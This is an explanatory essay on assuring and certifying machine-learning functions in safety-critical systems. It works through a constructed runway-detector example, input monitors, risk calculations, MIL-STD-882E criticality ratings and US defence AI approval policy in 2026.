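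Resemblance checks look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the function's training data. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tested one at the US Navy's Lakehurst centre. They hope eventually to track aircraft on carrier decks, but they experimented with rotated handwritten digits. Their monitor was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it. It reproduces familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar image. The difference grew as the digits were rotated further from the angles in the training data.

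A function can still be right on an unfamiliar input. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees got all the digits right at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120. A monitor that rejected everything beyond 10 degrees would have needlessly rejected the digits at 10 to 20 degrees. Goodman and colleagues report a correlation between unfamiliarity and the monitor's error, but not the miss rate or false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold, which a buyer needs. In OpenOOD, a public benchmark of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the methods do better on images very different from the training data than on similar ones.

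### Conformance constraints

*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) proposes a monitor made of simple formulas. The method looks for quantities that hardly vary in the training data and raises an alarm when a new input breaks the pattern. It needs neither the right answer for the new input nor access to the model.

Their main example is a model that predicts how late flights will arrive. They trained it only on daytime flights, for which arrival time minus departure time minus duration is always close to zero. For four sample flights, this difference is 0, −5, 5 and −2 minutes, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation σ of 3.6. The method allows values within four standard deviations of the mean, or about −15 to 14 minutes.

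Another flight leaves at 22:30 and arrives at 06:10 after 458 minutes. The data do not include the arrival date, so the formula gives 370 − 1,350 − 458 = −1,438 minutes, far outside the limits. The method turns the distance d beyond the nearest limit into a score:

violation = 1 − e^(−d/σ).

A flight inside the limits scores 0 and the overnight flight scores almost exactly 1. A result of 20 minutes would score about 0.8.

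The formula doesn't include delays, but it can predict errors in a model of delays because the model can use departure time plus duration in place of arrival time without losing accuracy on daytime flights. Two models that differ in this way give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs for overnight flights, so this is another case of underspecification.

Nobody could guess the right formulas for a table with dozens of columns, so the method finds them with principal component analysis. This standard technique produces uncorrelated weighted sums of the columns and ranks them by how much they vary. Fariha and colleagues give the most weight to the sums that vary least, whereas analysts usually keep those that vary most.

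One test used 5.4 million training records. The flight-delay model's average error was 19 minutes on new daytime flights and 81 on overnight ones, while the average violation rose from 0.02% to 28%. In a sample of 1,000 flights, all those with high violations had large errors. A few with low violations had large errors too, so the monitor would have missed them. Another model learned to identify 15 people from body sensors while they were lying, sitting or standing. As data from walking and running were added, its accuracy fell almost exactly in step with the rise in violations (a correlation of 0.99).

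These cases are favourable because overnight flights all break the same rule and running is very different from sitting. Linear formulas can miss curved relationships and raise false alarms when an input breaks a pattern that the model doesn't use. They also suit tables of numbers better than photographs, since individual pixels rarely have such stable relationships. The constructed airline could still use the method on the detector's outputs. For runways of the same width, the logarithms of the outline's width and the aircraft's distance add to a constant, so the method could learn the width check from recorded approaches.

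### Fitting a monitor without the training data

DoD suggests that a monitor check whether the system's current state was rare or unknown during learning, whether the input or output is outside the range seen during learning, and whether a very small change in the input would alter the output. Engineers can do the last check by running the function on slightly altered inputs, but the others require knowledge of the training data.

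A buyer who doesn't know what the training data contained has to fit the monitor to its own acceptance-test data, which represents what the buyer has seen rather than what the function has learned. Suppose an airline bought the delay model without knowing that it was trained only on daytime flights. If the airline fitted constraints to its own mix of day and overnight flights, the formula's value would vary widely, and the resulting monitor would accept overnight flights as normal.

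The airline can partly solve this by fitting the monitor only to cases in which the function did well, and testing it on the failures. In one respect this is better than fitting it to the training data, because somebody has seen the function succeed on these cases. But it works only for failures that occurred during the acceptance test. In the constructed example, it would not help with unmarked runways if every recorded runway had tyre marks.

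Fitting a monitor also uses up test data, because the monitor will look better on the recordings that engineers used to adjust it. Suppose the constructed airline has recorded 60 approaches outside the envelope. If it tests a finished monitor on all 60 and the monitor catches every one, the airline can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% for approaches of that kind. If it uses 20 of them to set the threshold and the monitor catches the other 40, it can claim with the same confidence only that the miss rate is below about 7%.

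A supplier that refuses to share its images might still agree to calculate conformance constraints from them and share only the formulas and limits, which would reveal much less. The airline could check the constraints for false alarms on its own recordings, but it would have to trust that the supplier had used the right data.

### Adding up the risk

Let q be the share of approaches outside the envelope, p_in and p_out the detector's dangerous failure rates inside and outside it, and m the share of outside approaches that the monitor misses. The risk per approach is then

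R = (1 − q) p_in + q m p_out.

Suppose that 2% of the example airline's approaches leave the envelope, for example because haze thickens on the way down. The detector fails on one approach in 1,000 inside the envelope and one in ten outside it. Without a monitor, m is 1 and the airline can expect 298 dangerous failures in 100,000 approaches. A monitor that misses 5% of the outside approaches reduces the expected number to 108. Even a perfect monitor would leave 98, because these failures occur inside the envelope.

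This sum leaves out the risk from false alarms, so the strictest monitor always comes out best. A stricter threshold causes more false alarms, and losing the outline in the middle of an approach is also a risk. Suppose that loss leads to danger one time in 500. The last column of the table includes this risk and also accounts for the detector failures that a false alarm happens to prevent by removing the outline.

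| Monitor (constructed; per 100,000 approaches) | Missed outside | False alarms inside | Dangerous failures by the simple sum | Alarms | Dangerous events including alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 298 | 0 | 298 |
| Loose | 20% | 0.5% | 138 | 2,090 | 142 |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | 108 | 4,840 | 115 |
| Strict | 1% | 20% | 100 | 21,580 | 124 |

The medium setting is now the safest, but about 61% of its alarms are false because the aircraft spends so little time outside the envelope. With so many false alarms, crews may start switching the monitor off, which would return the airline to the situation in the first row.

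p_out is the least certain number because the airline has hardly tested the detector outside its envelope. It also has to be the failure rate on the outside approaches that the monitor misses, which could be higher than the average for all outside approaches. If the monitor and the detector both perform poorly on faint runways, they will tend to fail on the same approaches. In the worst case, the detector fails on every approach that the monitor misses, and the medium setting produces 205 dangerous events instead of 115. A monitor that uses different sensors and methods from the detector makes such shared failures less likely.

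### Changes after approval

Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time, for example as a camera lens gets scratched. Nobody labels images during a flight, so the airline will rarely know straight away whether the detector has become less accurate, but it can count alarms. With 60 approaches a day and the medium monitor, it should expect about 87 alarms in a 30-day month. More than 115 would be very unlikely by chance if approaches were independent. Bad weather affects many approaches at once, so the airline should compare each month with the same season in earlier years before attributing extra alarms to the detector.

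An overall alarm count can hide changes that cancel each other out. Fariha and colleagues simulated this by having people in their sensor data swap activities one at a time, so that the group still looked much the same. A method that modelled only the whole group missed the change, but separate constraints for each person detected it. The airline should likewise count alarms separately for each airport.

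Supplier updates are harder to handle. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main function, because the monitor and backup guarantee safety whatever the main function does. ASTM also intends its standard to allow upgrades after certification with few changes to the approval. The argument is strong for Auto GCAS, which can predict a collision with the ground without knowing anything about the pilot. It is much weaker for the runway detector, because most of the risk in the table comes from failures inside the envelope that the monitor doesn't catch, and an update could double them. The monitor may also not suit the new version if engineers fitted it to the old version's successes.

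Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan containing a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For AI devices, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

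In a similar plan for the constructed detector, the supplier could retrain the same kind of model on new images from the 12 approved airports. The airline would test each version on 3,000 fresh approaches, repeat the earlier wet-runway tests and measure the monitor's miss rate again. It would keep the old version as a fallback. The plan should compare every update with the original limit, not just with the previous version, because if each update may raise the failure rate by up to 10%, ten updates can multiply it by 2.6.

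| Change (constructed example) | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model within the plan | Run the agreed tests; keep the certificate if the new version passes |
| An airport resurfaces its runway | Suspend that airport until new test approaches succeed |
| The airline adds airports or night flights | Reopen the certificate for the new conditions |
| The airline fits a different camera | Reopen it, because all the test images came from the old one |
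| Engineers move the monitor's threshold | Calculate the risk again; reopen the certificate if it exceeds the approved limit |
| The supplier starts from a different pretrained model | Reopen it, because side effects may have changed |

Some developers want the function to retrain itself in service. Goodman and colleagues built a system that replaces its weights only if the new ones meet the performance standards and the current ones either fail them or do worse than the new ones. By default a person must also approve the change, but the operator can turn that requirement off. Retraining kept accuracy higher when the images changed slowly and made little difference when they changed quickly. Live images had no labels, so the system could not measure its accuracy on them and relied on its own confidence scores.

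## Deciding what to certify, and on what conditions

The hypothetical airline now has recordings, test results and a contract, and an official has to decide whether they justify certification. Safety engineers organise such material into an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with one claim, break it into parts that somebody can check, and record what supports each part and what could still be wrong with it.

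### An assurance case for the runway detector

The airline in the constructed example makes this claim:

With 95% confidence, this version of the detector shows the crew a misplaced outline without a warning on fewer than one approach in 1,000. The claim covers daylight approaches to 12 named airports, with visibility of at least 5 km, a dry or damp runway, the approach lights on and the sun not low ahead.

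The airline counts a misplaced outline as a failure only if it stays on the display for two seconds or more. A single bad image, like each of the 12 in the approach-light test, doesn't count by itself.

| Part of the claim (constructed example) | Evidence | What the unseen training data leaves open | What the airline does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The envelope is in the right place | Recorded approaches; the test with the lights edited out | Other features that never varied in training, such as tyre marks | Names the airports, and suspends any that resurfaces its runway |
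| The failure rate is below one in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches without a failure, all flown after the supplier froze the weights | Very little, if the mix of approaches stays the same | Approves only the seasons it has recorded |
| The crew get a warning outside the envelope | 60 approaches outside it, all caught by the monitor | Whether the monitor recognises images that are unfamiliar to the detector | Also checks the outline against the runway's known width |
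| The crew notice a wrong outline | Simulator sessions | Nothing | Restricts how crews may use the outline |
| The aircraft runs the version that the airline tested | Matching hashes of the weights | Nothing | Tests every new version |

Access to the supplier's training images would help the airline most in setting the detector's operating limits. If the airline inspected the images and found that a third of the runways had no tyre marks, it would have some reason to expect the detector to cope with a resurfaced runway, and could check this with a short series of test approaches. Without the images, it has to treat the resurfaced runway as a new condition. Its estimate of the failure rate depends much less on access to the images, because it tested the detector only on new approaches.

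At 60 suitable approaches a day, the airline can record 3,000 in 50 days. If it records them all in June and July, it will have no evidence about bare fields or snow beside the runway. It could instead record about one approach in seven throughout a year, which would cover every season but delay the decision by ten months. An approval limited to summer would let it start sooner.

The airline makes about 21,900 suitable approaches a year, so the claim allows for up to 22 misplaced outlines a year without a warning. The official needs to know whether crews would follow them. If the airline shows crews deliberately misplaced outlines in 300 simulator sessions and no crew follows one, it can say with 95% confidence that crews would follow fewer than one in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one approach in 100,000 on which a crew follows a wrong outline, or about one every four or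 five years.

The true rate may be far lower, but the airline hasn't shown this, and it can be only 90% sure that both limits hold at once. The multiplication also assumes that crews are as good at noticing errors on the approaches where the detector makes them as on any other, but haze would make the runway harder to see for both the detector and the crews. Pilots may also be more alert in a simulator than in service, where they would see hundreds of correct outlines before a wrong one. The official therefore decides that crews may use the outline only as a prompt to look for the runway, and must align the aircraft using their other instruments and their own view.

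### How MIL-STD-882E sets the level of rigour

US military engineers make a similar judgement with MIL-STD-882E. They rate how severe the harm from a failure could be, from catastrophic (which includes deaths) to negligible. They also put the software in one of five control categories:

1. Autonomous software controls something hazardous, and nobody can intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for a person or an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately.
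3. Redundant fault-tolerant software has several independent safeguards against each hazard.
4. Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. The remaining software has no effect on safety.

Severity and control category together give a software criticality index, where 1 demands the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
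|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, the engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analyses at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further.

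Suppose an air force bought the constructed runway detector and judged that a misplaced outline could cause a fatal crash. If the detector steered the aircraft, its index would be 1. If it only drew an outline, and several independent checks could catch a wrong one, the index would be 2. If crews used the outline only as a prompt to look for the runway, the index might be 3. The model would be the same in all three cases. A supplier has an interest in arguing for a higher number, so the safety reviewers should check that crews can do without the outline.

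### The two delivery robots

The delivery-robot mock-up that Nagy used to try out the data measurements came from a wider study of hazard analysis. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), writing with Loren Edwards, found that engineers can rate severity and control for an ML function in the usual way, but have difficulty carrying out the tasks that follow. Index 1, for example, requires analysis of the code, which may include MC/DC testing. They conclude that it would likely be impossible to complete the full set of tasks for an ML function that could cause a catastrophe.

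Engineers can easily reach full coverage of a neural network, but the result is nearly worthless as evidence. Without better methods of analysis, Nagy and Sivapragasam think the most effective remedy is to make the function less important to safety, either by reducing the harm it could do or by giving it less control. For software that could contribute to a catastrophe by controlling hardware or supplying critical information, they recommend aiming for category 3.

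In the study's fictional mission, two identical robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks and then walk to a single recipient, each carrying a package. They follow satellite-navigation waypoints until they are within a set distance of the recipient. A separate function then switches navigation to an image-recognition network, which looks for the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared images. It also has to avoid obstacles and people trying to steal the package. The developers have many synthetic images for training and some real ones, but the background clutter is all synthetic. The packages are hazardous, so delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident.

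Another network, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts the robots' speed and direction so that they arrive together. The recipient won't wait for a second package, so a late robot might give its package to somebody else. A timing function can therefore be as dangerous as the function that recognises people. Engineers who rated each function by how sensitive its task sounds would probably miss this.

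Nagy and Sivapragasam use a short scoring test to find the functions that need extra scrutiny. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they used only a sample of the cases that could occur. If it scores even one point, the developers must explain why ordinary code wouldn't do the job, and whether a person or conventional technology could check the function's decisions. If no check is possible, they have to document the function's weaknesses, the source and amount of its training data, and whether an outsider will review the data. Evidence about data therefore matters most where designers can't reduce the function's control.

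The robots' designer could keep each package locked until the recipient enters a code. A robot might still walk up to the wrong person, but that person couldn't open the package. Engineers can verify a lock by conventional methods, and it works regardless of what images the network learned from. The lock wouldn't keep a robot from walking into traffic, so each hazard needs its own safeguard.

Nagy and Sivapragasam say engineers should also ask what happens if another part of the system sends the function corrupted data. The developers may need more training examples with such corruption, and they have to judge whether these resemble what would happen in service. The mock-up was still being implemented when the paper came out, so the paper has no measurements of how much any of these steps reduced accidents. It relied on the 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E, and a buyer should check for a revision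 before citing the standard in a contract.

### Data, tests or less authority

In their slides for the same symposium, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) compare an ML function to a person in a critical job. Both need the right training, and both can be expected to succeed most of the time, but not always. Aviation authorities license pilots based on training records, examinations and restrictions on what a new pilot may fly. Much of the disagreement about certifying ML functions is about which of these three should count most.

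EASA puts a lot of weight on learning assurance, meaning planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training process. The joint aviation standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, takes a similar approach. The argument for it is that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, and that testers don't know which conditions they have overlooked. For example, a reviewer who learns that developers deleted blurred images can predict, before anyone flies, that the function will have trouble in rain.

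Nessler and colleagues would reply that nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from the composition of its training set. EASA's research project found no data measurement that was sufficient by itself, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on identical data behaved differently. These are strong objections to certifying a model because its data scored well, but weaker objections to examining the data, since one discovery such as the deleted images can be enough to narrow an envelope. I think data evidence is more useful for finding reasons to refuse a model than for supporting a failure rate.

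Independent testing can support a claim about the failure rate even if the supplier's records are missing or wrong. The Michigan hospitals discovered how poorly Epic's sepsis model worked for their patients without seeing its training data. The main objection is cost, since buyers can afford to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 1,000 much more often than one in a million. Advocates of data evidence can also fairly ask what a buyer should do about a rare condition that didn't come up in testing.

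Limiting the function's authority deals with some of those conditions, because a good safeguard works even when nobody knows why the function failed. This is the best argument for the Navy engineers' position. But the safeguard, which is often a person, then has to be reliable. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that service members need to understand a system's limits instead of defaulting to its judgement. Establishing those limits still requires tests. Limiting the function's authority can also remove the reason for buying it. For example, a missile-defence system that waited for a person to confirm every target might be too slow to be useful.

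A buyer would do best to decide first how much authority to give the function, because that determines how low a failure rate the tests have to demonstrate. If the buyer can afford those tests, access to the training data is helpful but not essential. If it can't, it must either get evidence about the data to cover what the tests miss or reduce the function's authority further. In the constructed airline example, telling crews not to steer by the outline costs much less than recording hundreds of thousands of approaches.

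The joint aviation standard is still a draft and EASA's specifications are still a proposal, so for now applicants have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on much of their evidence. The draft standard stops at assurance level C, so it would not help a buyer who wanted a detector to steer an aircraft.

The directive JSP 936 sets out the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. The ministry also has Responsible AI Senior Officers, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their progress since 2024. A named senior officer gives engineers someone to go to when a supplier withholds data or a test goes badly, but the officer still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

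### Forms that approval can take

The official doesn't have to choose between approving everything the supplier intended and approving nothing.

| Form of approval | Evidence that suits it | In the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Full, for the whole intended use | Tests across the whole operational profile, good knowledge of the training data and a reliable backup | Not justified: the airline has not tested wet runways, a low sun ahead or unlit approaches |
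| Restricted to tested conditions | Fresh tests in those conditions, and a way to detect when the function leaves them | Justified for the 12 airports and the seasons recorded |
| Advisory use only | Evidence that people notice errors in time and can do the job without the function | Justified if crews align the aircraft by other means |
| Time-limited | Acceptable results so far, and a plan to collect more | Justified for 12 months, with every approach recorded |
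| Refused | Tests that show too many failures, or no affordable way to test and no backup | The right answer if the supplier wants the detector to steer |

An official can combine these forms. The hypothetical airline, for example, approves the detector for advisory use in tested conditions for 12 months. A restriction to tested conditions works only if somebody can tell when the conditions no longer hold. "Damp but not wet" might be a poor limit for an airport that reports runway conditions once an hour, because the runway could become wet between reports.

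A certificate can limit the function to advisory use, but that limit is hard to maintain. If the outline is right for months, crews may start to steer by it whatever the manual says. The airline could check for this by comparing the aircraft's path with the outline on approaches where the two disagree. If crews regularly follow the outline, the function has more authority than the official approved, and the airline should reopen the decision.

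The time limit is useful because a year of service produces much more evidence than the original test. If the true failure rate were close to the certified limit of one in 1,000, the airline would see about 22 failures in 21,900 approaches. If it saw none, it could lower that limit to about one in 7,300, with the same confidence, for approaches like those it had recorded. The official should decide before the year starts how many failures would end the approval early, because otherwise the airline will be tempted to explain each one away.

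A refusal should include its reasons so that the supplier knows what would change the decision. The airline could reject a steering function now and, if the supplier later added an independent means of alignment, reconsider it without repeating the work on the envelope.

The people who use the function also need to see the conditions. Nagy and Sivapragasam's list of everyone affected by a weapon's approval includes a programme manager who accepts the safety risk under pressure to meet a military requirement, and a sailor or soldier who assumes the system is safe and is "unaware of lack of safety rigor". An approval limited to dry and damp runways protects nobody if the limit appears only in the official's file. The airline should include the limit in the crew's manual and training, and show it on the display where possible.

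### Approving AI at the Pentagon in 2026

The US military is making these decisions under orders to move faster. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas with "blockers" to remove. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth has also said the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

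MIL-STD-882E is a military standard, and the rule that gives testers access to training data comes from a department manual. Neither is a statute, so the board appears able to waive both.

The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). Its Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The head of that office, Cameron Stanley, reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In his memo, Hegseth gave that under secretary the job of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. Michael therefore oversees both the waiving of test requirements and the office responsible for the safe use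 of AI.

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by Congress's auditors at GAO on 14 October 2026, examines how that responsibility works in practice under the department's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to speed up adoption by making systems trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. The central office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. GAO recommended that the office define roles in the council that discusses problems with Responsible AI, set how often the council meets, and address a staff shortage.

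GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, including systems for identifying targets and analysing surveillance. KJZZ reported that six said their teams had identified risks in operating the system. That isn't necessarily bad, since a team that reports no risks may not have looked for them. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. This is more worrying because testers check a system against its requirements, so they may never test for a safety need that the requirements omit. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to estimate a rate for all 378.

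By April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems in that period that more collaboration could have helped with. The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

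Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument, because delay can also lead to deaths if soldiers have to keep using a worse tool. Hegseth wants operators to try systems in the field and give feedback within days, which could reveal faults that no laboratory test would find. For a model that drafts routine reports, a month of supervised use may well provide better evidence than a year of committee review.

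Critics reply that careful testing is part of making a system useful in combat. Daniels told Military Times that the military should consider responsible AI "the same as operationally effective AI", and that operators need testing and training to understand where a system stops being reliable. In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. The argument for careful testing is strongest for systems whose first serious failure in the field could kill someone.

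How much testers can show in 30 days depends on how quickly they can run independent trials. An automated test of a language model could easily include 100 new tasks a day, if somebody can write them and score the answers reliably. If the model failed none of the resulting 3,000 tasks, the test would support a limit of one failure in 1,000. At 60 approaches a day, the constructed airline would get 1,800 trials, which would support a limit of about one in 600 if there were no failures. A system for planning attacks might need a realistic exercise for each trial. With one exercise a day and no failures, the testers could show only that it fails in fewer than about 10% of such exercises.

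The strategy covers uses at both ends of this range. One project gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, and another develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". MIL-STD-882E would separate these by severity and control, but the 30-day target applies equally to both. The department could keep the target for models whose mistakes a person can easily correct, and allow more time where a mistake could kill someone.
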